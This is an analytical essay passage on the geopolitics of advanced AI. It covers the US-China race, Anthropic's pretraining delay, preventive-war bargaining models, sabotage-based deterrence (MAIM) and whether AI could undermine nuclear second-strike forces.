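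Racing also weakens the argument that a lead would make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States would want to use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. In a close race, officials might accept a high risk of losing control of AI because they thought losing to China would be worse.

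Restraint is also risky, because a democracy that held back while its rival raced would get the worst outcome in the table and might find out too late to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state can be certain its rival will race no matter what, and that a state can use deterrence and cooperation to change its rival's plans. They do not say what a state should do if it were certain.

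### Is there a race already?

American officials often talk as if the United States were in a race with China to build advanced AI. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. In September 2026, President Trump insisted that the country was leading China "and all others" and would continue to do so.

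American policy has been less consistent. The government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

The evidence that China's government is racing is thin. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, found that the Communist Party had not said clearly whether it wanted AI that would give it a decisive advantage. The Party treated AI as one major priority among many and seemed mostly interested in specific applications. According to the same essay, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the 2024 commission cited no evidence for its claims about Chinese intentions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI and international cooperation, found no support in public statements, investment or the concentration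 of resources for the idea that China was racing to AGI. He concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a Chinese race for superintelligence.

This evidence is a better guide to China's public position than to its plans. A secret programme would not show up in speeches, much of the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and several critics of racing rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. At least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, has made AGI its primary objective. Chinese developers could also catch up with American ones without their government ever deciding to race, and an American official worried about being overtaken might care more about how close the Chinese developers were than about how they got there.

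AI companies are competing with each other. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead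 of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so the delay to dangerous capabilities is probably much shorter than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

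The group expects more delay from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period before a company can use a new AI model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the forecasting model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions. But it makes sense that a waiting period would cause more delay than one late training run, because it slows every round of AI helping to build better AI.

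Competition with China limits how long such delays can be. A six-week delay is between a ninth and a quarter of an American lead of 6 to 12 months. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risks. A delay of that length is at least as long as the whole lead, so it would require either Chinese cooperation or a bigger lead. Withholding chips might produce a bigger lead, but it could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

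The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

### Mobilisation

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, shows how fear of an enemy can speed up research. Physicists who had fled Europe warned in 1939 that Germany might build a bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945, after building whole industries to make the material for it. The German programme stayed small because officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this for most of the war, and they carried on after Germany surrendered. A state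 can therefore race for years against a rival that is making little effort. It can also create the race it feared, as when the American bomb pushed the Soviet Union to build its own.

A wartime government mobilising for AI could use powers that companies lack to waive permits for power projects, give data centres electricity ahead of other users and make rival companies pool their chips. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, partly because American power projects spend years waiting for permits. China might gain less from emergency powers because it already builds quickly. In the decade before 2024, it added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States had.

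But an army at war would also want chips for intelligence and targeting, which would leave fewer for training new models. Secrecy would stop researchers from learning from other laboratories, and many foreign researchers would have to leave.

The Manhattan Project's main sites were also far beyond the reach of German and Japanese bombers, an advantage that AI programmes would lack. Long-range missiles can reach data centres and power stations, and hackers can attack them from anywhere. AI developers also depend on a steady supply of new chips, many of which are made in Taiwan, which the United States and China might fight over.

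### Taiwan and the chip supply

A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

A blockade could stop the chip plants without bombing them, because they need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Even if China captured the plants undamaged, it might be unable to run them, because many of their machines depend on foreign suppliers.

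If war cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, American and Chinese developers could still use the chips they had to run existing models and train new ones, but they could not keep building much larger data centres. More of their progress would have to come from better algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that algorithms accounted for at least half of AI progress, so losing Taiwan's chips would slow AI development a lot without stopping it.

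Damage elsewhere would add to the delay. Data centres need transformers, cooling equipment and network cables, and a war could destroy these even if nobody was targeting AI. A state might also strike a rival's AI projects deliberately. Trade between the United States and China would largely stop, so China would lose any American chips it could still buy and American manufacturers would lose Chinese materials.

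### Who would lead after a war over Taiwan?

The United States would probably lead at first, because it would start with better models and more advanced chips. After that, much would depend on how many chips each side could make without Taiwan. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could already make chips good enough for advanced AI. Huawei's best AI chip then gave about a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. It was unclear how many such chips China could produce, and its industry has had more than two years to improve since. The United States has some advanced plants and could buy chips from South Korea, but South Korean plants might be within range of the fighting.

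A calculation with invented numbers shows how much production matters. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of computing power and China with 20, and that without Taiwan the United States adds 10 units a year and China adds 15. China catches up after 16 years. If China can add 50 units a year instead, it catches up in two. Neither government would know the other's production very well, so they could easily disagree about who would win.

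Export controls have already cut China off from many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so it would have less to lose if production there stopped. They also give China a reason to build more chip plants at home. The controls may therefore strengthen the American lead in peacetime but make that lead more vulnerable in a war over Taiwan.

A war that slows AI development in both countries could still widen the gap between them. The time a country needs to reach a given level of AI is roughly the work remaining divided by its pace. Suppose that, at peacetime pace, the leader is one year away from automating AI research and the follower is two years away. If a war halves both countries' pace, they need two and four years, so the gap doubles from one year to two. If it halves the leader's pace but cuts the follower's to a quarter, they need two and eight years, and the gap grows to six. If it cuts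 the leader's pace to a quarter and halves the follower's, both need four years and the gap disappears.

A longer gap would be less useful if the leader needed new factories to turn better AI into weapons, because the war would delay those too. But AI could help with hacking, planning and propaganda without many new factories, so the leader could use the extra years there. A follower could close the gap by stealing the leader's model, provided it had enough chips left to run it.

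The gap might keep growing after a ceasefire. Advanced chip plants take years to build, and each needs specialised machines that only a few companies make. A country with working plants outside the war zone could expand its AI programme while its rival was still rebuilding.

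## Why a coming AI advantage could provoke a preventive war

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI might attack while it still has a good chance of winning. A successful attack could stop a regime that was on its way to dominating everyone else, but if the attack failed, or if the attacker was the more dangerous of the two states, it could make totalitarian lock-in more likely.

### The commitment problem

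War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a deal. A side with a three-in-four chance of winning, for example, could get about three-quarters of whatever is in dispute without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states often fail to make such deals. Sometimes each side hides its strength, so they disagree about the odds. But war can also break out between states that understand each other perfectly, because no higher authority can make a state keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

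The problem is worst when power is shifting. A rising state can promise to keep treating its rival fairly, but once it is stronger, it will demand more because it can threaten a war it would probably win. Its rival can see this coming and may prefer to fight now. On Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have driven a very hard bargain with it if Iraq had controlled much of the Gulf's oil.

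Powell (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far enough and fast enough compared with what a war would destroy. In a simple version of the model, two states divide something worth 1 each year, such as territory or influence. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, but the war does lasting damage that lowers the declining state's payoff by c_D a year and the rising state's by c_R. The declining state wins with probability p if it fights now and p′ if it fights next year or later. This year has weight 1 − δ, and all later years together have weight δ.

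- If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c_D a year.
- If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is everything, which is worth 1.
- From next year, the rising state could fight and expect 1 − p′ − c_R a year, so it will never settle for less. The most it can credibly leave its rival is the remainder, p′ + c_R.

The declining state therefore does better by fighting now if

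p − c_D > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c_R)

The table works this out for four cases with invented numbers. The current chance of winning (p) is 0.5 in all of them.

| Case | δ | p′ | Costs of war | Value of fighting now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 each | 0.40 | 0.235 | War |
| Sudden decline, ruinous war | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 each | 0.05 | 0.55 | Peace |
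| First step of a slow decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 each | 0.40 | 0.595 | Peace |
| Permanent subjection, ruinous war now | 0.99 | 0 | 0.45 for the declining state now, none for the rising state later | 0.05 | 0.01 | War |

For governments that care almost entirely about the future, the condition simplifies to p − p′ > c_D + c_R. They attack if their chance of winning is about to fall by more than the war's combined cost to both sides. That chance falls by 0.45 in both cases, but the war costs 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second, so they attack only in the first.

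The third case shows why speed matters. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 0.05 a year, the rising state can make up for that loss with generous terms in the early years. An AI lead that took decades to change the military balance would give governments time to bargain in this way, but an intelligence explosion might not.

Fearon's model treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, so it matters less the further ahead a government looks. A nuclear war is better described as causing lasting damage.

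### Why permanent subjection is different

Most defeats in international politics are reversible. France lost Alsace and much of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and got them back after the First World War. A government can accept a bad settlement if it expects to recover later. If it expects a rival's rule to be locked in, it sees no later chance to recover, so the distant future counts for more in its decision, which corresponds to a higher δ in the model.

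The stakes also rise, which lowers the costs in the formula because they are measured as shares of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If a war would do damage worth 45 a year in a dispute worth 100, the cost is 0.45. If the same war would decide whether the country stayed independent, and its leaders valued that at 450, the cost would be 0.1. The states would have moved from the second row of the table to the first without any change in their weapons. This effect has a limit, because leaders can't preserve their country's independence through a war that destroys the country.

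A decisive strategic advantage also removes the rising state's reason to make concessions. In the second case, the declining state can expect about half of everything even though it would lose a later war, because its rival still wants to avoid the damage. A state that could disarm its rival without suffering any damage would not need to offer such a deal. The last row shows how this could make even a ruinous war look better to the declining state than waiting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about treaties. A state that breaks one usually loses trade and allies, but other countries could not punish a state with a decisive advantage.

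The United States might try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use an AI lead to threaten other countries' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how it could do this. One difficulty is that the promise would have to hold when the United States is far stronger than it is now. A financial penalty that seems enormous today might be trivial after an AI boom, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The leaders who made the promise could also be replaced, or could change as they gained power. The promise would be more credible if the United States made itself unable to break it, but the strongest ways of doing this depend on technology that does not exist yet.

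Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or how it would use it. In these cases, reassurance only has to make war look worse than waiting, and it doesn't have to last forever if rivals expect to catch up.

The rising state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' temptation to attack. An AI leader could share its models, and copying a model is much easier than handing over a province. But if the rival is a totalitarian regime, the models would help it control its own people.

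AI could also make striking first more valuable. If a surprise cyberattack gave a state a 65% chance of winning, and waiting to be attacked left it with 40%, striking first would add 25 percentage points. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division would be stable if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were less than that, say 20% of the value of what they were disputing. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, since each side gives the other an advantage by waiting. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but they leave less room for a deal when something else is already pushing states towards war.

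### Declining powers before AI

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars tend to start when a dominant military power expects a steep decline. He applies this to cases from ancient Greece to the twentieth century, including both world wars. Rendall and colleagues cite the book as evidence that states have attacked because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

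Germany in 1914 is the best-known example. Its leaders believed that Russia's army was growing dangerously strong. Fearon points out that Russia could have hurt Germany without invading anyone. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which might have broken up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Even here, the preventive motive explains only part of what happened. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

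Copeland also explains Hitler's war largely by fear of Soviet growth, while many historians put more weight on Nazi ideology. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a leader who already wants conquest will notice that the chances of success are getting worse.

A list of wars also leaves out the declines that ended peacefully. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without going to war, and the Soviet Union did not attack anyone to stop its own collapse. Fear of decline can help cause a great power war, but we can't tell from the historical cases how often it does.

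German leaders risked war in 1914 to stop Russia's rise, and the consequences matter for lock-in. The war brought down the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies and helped the Bolsheviks take power. The state the Bolsheviks built became totalitarian under Stalin.

### The American debate of 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it stayed far ahead for years after. Everyone could see that the lead would shrink. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly widespread in these years, especially in the air force. Some people wanted to threaten war instead. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that such a threat could force the Soviet Union to accept a world authority.

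Some senior American officials talked about preventive war against the Soviet Union. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether a duty to future generations might one day require the United States to choose the moment for war. But by the end of 1954, official policy ruled out preventive war.

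Several things held the Americans back from preventive war. At first they had few bombs, perhaps 50 in mid-1948. A military study in 1949 concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and planners expected the Red Army to overrun much of western Europe. By the time the Americans had enough bombs to do far more damage, the Soviet Union could hit back. Many officials also found an unprovoked attack repugnant, and Eisenhower asked what anybody would do with a ruined country stretching from central Europe to the Pacific.

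American intelligence was also poor. In 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, about four years later than it did. A president who relied on that estimate to plan a strike just before the first test would have been too late.

In the model's terms, American leaders thought a war would be very damaging and the peace that followed Soviet armament would be bearable. They were right about the peace, though it nearly failed more than once. The Soviet Union built its arsenal but still collapsed in 1991, largely for internal reasons. This case is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks, because an AI-equipped regime might not collapse in the same way. Loyal AI officials and soldiers would remove many of the internal causes.

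### Sabotage as a deterrent

If states would rather attack than let a rival dominate them, the threat of attack might deter any state from seeking dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on this idea. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

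*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival would expect one of two dangers if a state made an all-out bid for superintelligence. The state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and dominate everyone else, which could lead to an "unshakable totalitarian regime". The rival has good reason to stop the project in either case. It could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as a cyberattack that spoils a training run. If those failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. A state that expected this response would see no point in making the bid.

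Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. But they think governments need to maintain the arrangement by making clear how they would escalate, so that a cyberattack does not accidentally lead to nuclear war. They also recommend that governments build large data centres far from cities and give each other enough information to tell a commercial project from a bid for dominance.

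Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from similar premises but put more weight on the chance that deterrence fails. They respond to the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese and Russian leaders believe this too, they would see an American project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents, and a limited attack on data centres or chip plants could look safer than letting the project finish. They would have to attack before it finished, because a decisive advantage would leave them unable to deter the United States afterwards.

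Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or rivals might think they could win the race themselves. None of these does much to support the case for racing. Advocates of racing usually assume that rivals understand the stakes. A project that needs vast data centres would be hard to hide. And if rivals have a real chance of winning, the United States might lose. They conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence and check that everyone complies.

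A private company could provoke the same fears without any government project. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Under MAIM, governments would have to react to a rival's progress in AI, which is much harder to see because satellite photographs of a data centre reveal little about its software. Spies inside the leading projects would help, but a government could not be sure they had seen everything.

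Even with perfect information, a government would still have to judge when to strike. AI has no clear threshold like a first nuclear test. A strike that came too early would look like unprovoked aggression, and one that came too late could fail. Coding agents already do much of the work in AI engineering, and no government has bombed a data centre in response, so any red line lies beyond that level of automation. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

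Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of the three later repeated the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

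A smaller attack might only cause delay. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme that continued until the 1991 war. An AI project could be even harder to stop, because engineers can keep copies of a model in many places and would still know how to train one after a bombing. In their 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that such sabotage would probably fail. Rendall and colleagues are less certain, saying it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

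Rendall and colleagues also doubt that leaders would believe in the danger. Nobody has seen a superintelligent AI, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. Yet President Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a leader might do so again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

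*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, concludes that the probability of a preventive war over advanced AI is low in absolute terms. According to a later RAND report, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the risk depends on how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think that whoever gets it first will stay ahead.

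These beliefs matter whether or not they are true. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that a government might attack anyway if it feared that a rival was about to escape that threat. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely.

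The contributors also disagree about whether faster development would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks it might be, if the race were also more open, because the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

States can also make an attack less attractive. Mueller suggests protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation and offering rivals reassurance or rewards for holding back. Retaliation is difficult if the victim can't prove who carried out a cyberattack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military AI its rivals develop. Spreading data centres out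 and hardening them would make a surprise attack less tempting. But if a would-be totalitarian power did the same, its rivals would find it harder to stop a bid for dominance.

I think the objections make a deliberate bombing campaign unlikely while AI progress is gradual and its military value is uncertain. They apply less to a rapid intelligence explosion, when leaders might have better evidence of the danger and very little time to act. They also make MAIM a weak protection against lock-in, because a determined regime may ignore a threat that its rivals are unlikely to carry out.

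### When a strike would prevent lock-in

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, because a state with AGI would have stronger forces and clearer evidence of what the technology could do. Under the formula, such a state also does better by fighting if it would win 95% of the time now but only 50% once its rival caught up. With δ at 0.9 and both costs at 0.1, fighting is worth 0.85 and the best credible peace 0.64.

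This weakens the argument that preventive war protects the world from lock-in. An attack to stop a monopoly may restore a balance of power, but a successful attack to preserve a monopoly removes the strongest outside check on the winner. A totalitarian winner would then be much closer to lasting rule. A democratic winner might use its power better, but it could still turn totalitarian later.

Bombing a would-be monopolist's data centres would delay its AI project, perhaps by a year or two, but the delay helps only if other countries use it to catch up, negotiate limits or find some other defence. The attacker might use the delay to build a monopoly of its own.

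A failed attack could be worse than no attack. It would give the target's government a strong case for emergency powers, secrecy and military control of its AI companies. Once the target had rebuilt, it would also have less reason to show restraint towards the attacker.

These possibilities can go into a rough test. Let a be the chance of lock-in if nobody attacks, s the chance that the attack stops the project, b the chance of lock-in after a successful attack, and f the chance after a failed one. An attack lowers the risk of lock-in if

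s × b + (1 − s) × f < a

Suppose a = 20%, b = 5% and f = 30%. The attack then lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the attacker is as likely as its target to lock in its own rule, b rises to 20%, and even certain success would not lower the risk. The test does not count the people the war would kill, so an attack could pass it and still be a terrible decision.

A strike therefore has the best chance of preventing lock-in when a totalitarian state is close to a decisive lead, a limited attack can set its AI project back by years, and several other states are near enough to catch up. Even then, the attacker has to keep the war from spreading. These conditions are hard to meet together. Evidence that the lead is nearly decisive may appear only when the project is too well protected to stop, and an attack large enough to cause years of delay would be hard to keep limited.

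Governments would not choose their targets by this test. Chinese leaders might attack an American project because they feared for the Communist Party's rule, whatever the United States intended to do with its AI. A successful attack could prevent American domination but leave the Party free to entrench itself at home.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 shows how badly a preventive attack can turn out for the attacker. An American embargo was draining Japan's oil reserves, the American navy was growing quickly, and Japanese leaders believed their chances in a war would only get worse. The attack sank or damaged much of the American Pacific fleet, but the United States then mobilised its economy, built the atomic bomb and occupied Japan less than four years later. It helped make Japan a democracy, which a totalitarian winner would have had little reason to do.

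## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. A regime that wanted to rule the world would have to overcome several nuclear-armed governments, each of which would have little to lose by using its weapons once conquest was near. AI might help the regime find and destroy those weapons, cut communications with the people who launch them, or shoot down the missiles. It might also make the regime so rich that its rivals gave in without a fight.

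### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability when its nuclear forces can survive an attack and destroy the attacker. States get this capability by making their weapons hard to destroy or hard to find. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China drive some of their missiles around on large trucks.

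In an essay for the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk. A government fighting for its survival will probably outbid one that only wants to expand, so trying to conquer a nuclear power is irrational even for a much richer state.

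The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, but the United States still has little leverage over what Russian leaders care about most. Nuclear weapons give less protection to anything a government would not risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon thinks the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might take some disputed territory from a nuclear power, but he doesn't think it could take the capital.

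### How reliable a disarming strike would have to be

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike." Suppose the rival has 600 warheads, roughly China's total according to the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, and the attacker has an equal, independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive |
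|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

A 99% success rate would be extraordinary for any military operation, but it would leave about six warheads, each able to destroy much of a city. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% to have a 90% chance of leaving none.

In practice, an attack that misses one warhead will often miss several, because many warheads share a submarine or a command post. If the 600 warheads were on six submarines and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each one, it would have a 94% chance of destroying everything. But in the other 6% of cases, at least 100 warheads would survive.

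Some attackers might accept a strike that leaves a few warheads intact. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests that authoritarian regimes and countries already at war may be more willing to absorb losses. This matters for lock-in because a ruler willing to lose two cities to control the world is harder to deter than one unwilling to lose any. But even with a 99% success rate, the first example gives only a 6% chance that two or fewer warheads would survive.

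### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the noise of ships and waves masks their faint sounds. They are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals, such as sonar readings, small magnetic disturbances from steel hulls, and wakes in satellite radar images. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large network of radar satellites, along with satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. The lasers might reveal a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Because satellites would catch only glimpses, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine until the attack, and the whole system would have to work on every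 submarine at once.

The defender has cheaper options. It can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jam or deceive sensors, and keep its submarines close to home, where its navy can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

The Cold War offers some support for both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. This shows that a country's submarines can remain trackable for years. But Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike. He also cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least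 another 20 years.

### Finding mobile launchers and destroying silos

AI looks more useful for finding truck-mounted missile launchers. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than human analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, which provides plenty of pictures for training software. An attacker could destroy a launcher without knowing its exact position by covering a small area with nuclear explosions, so AI would help mainly by shrinking the area to be covered.

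The faster a missile truck can move, the larger the area an attacker has to search. A truck that can drive in any direction at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 700 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last saw it. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Defenders can also hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, dig tunnels, and move under cloud or at night. In a crisis, they could shoot down satellites. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI.

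A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier. Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in known garrisons and have only a few submarines at sea. The trucks would be hard to find only if the defender had enough warning to send them out. A government that feared an AI-guided attack could keep more of them on the move at all times, but that would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

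Silos don't move, so they survive by being hard to destroy. In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were making both hardening and hiding less effective. Their work is the best-known evidence against the view that second-strike forces are permanently safe. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads, which produce less fallout. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike could then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and that leaders might be more willing to order one as a result.

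The defender could still fire its silo missiles while the attacker's were in the air, which is called launch on warning. To prevent this, the attacker could fire from submarines near the defender's coast. On a low, flat path, a missile could travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, and Pimpale estimates that the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply. They could respond faster if they prepared in advance, but then they would have less time to recognise a false alarm.

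### Missile defence

If missile defence could stop the surviving warheads, a first strike would not have to be perfect. If the strike had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead and the defence stopped 90% of the rest, the chance that none got through would be 55%, as in the third row of the table. If the defence stopped 99%, the chance would be 94%.

No country's missile defenses are close to overcoming nuclear deterrence. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors that protect it from long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have a 96% chance of stopping each one, but only about a 63% chance of stopping all 11. These estimates don't account for decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors.

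The alternative is to hit missiles from space soon after launch, before they release warheads and decoys. Most interceptors would be in the wrong part of their orbit at any moment, so the defender would need a huge number of them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors.

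Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork that make aerospace products expensive. An interceptor might then cost $100,000, while a rival without comparable AI would still pay $1 million for each missile.

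That example requires interceptor costs to fall by a factor of 100. Pimpale's main forecast is a factor of about 10 by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two costs equal. Even a factor of 10 may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration account for 49% to 69% of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing and components, which include some office work but also need materials, machines and launches.

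A rival would also have time to respond. The Trump administration estimated that its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build, and a rival could watch the satellites going up. It could then build more missiles, or weapons that bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles to a coastal target. A country could also smuggle bombs into its rival's territory in advance. Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025, so such smuggling is possible even against a large security service.

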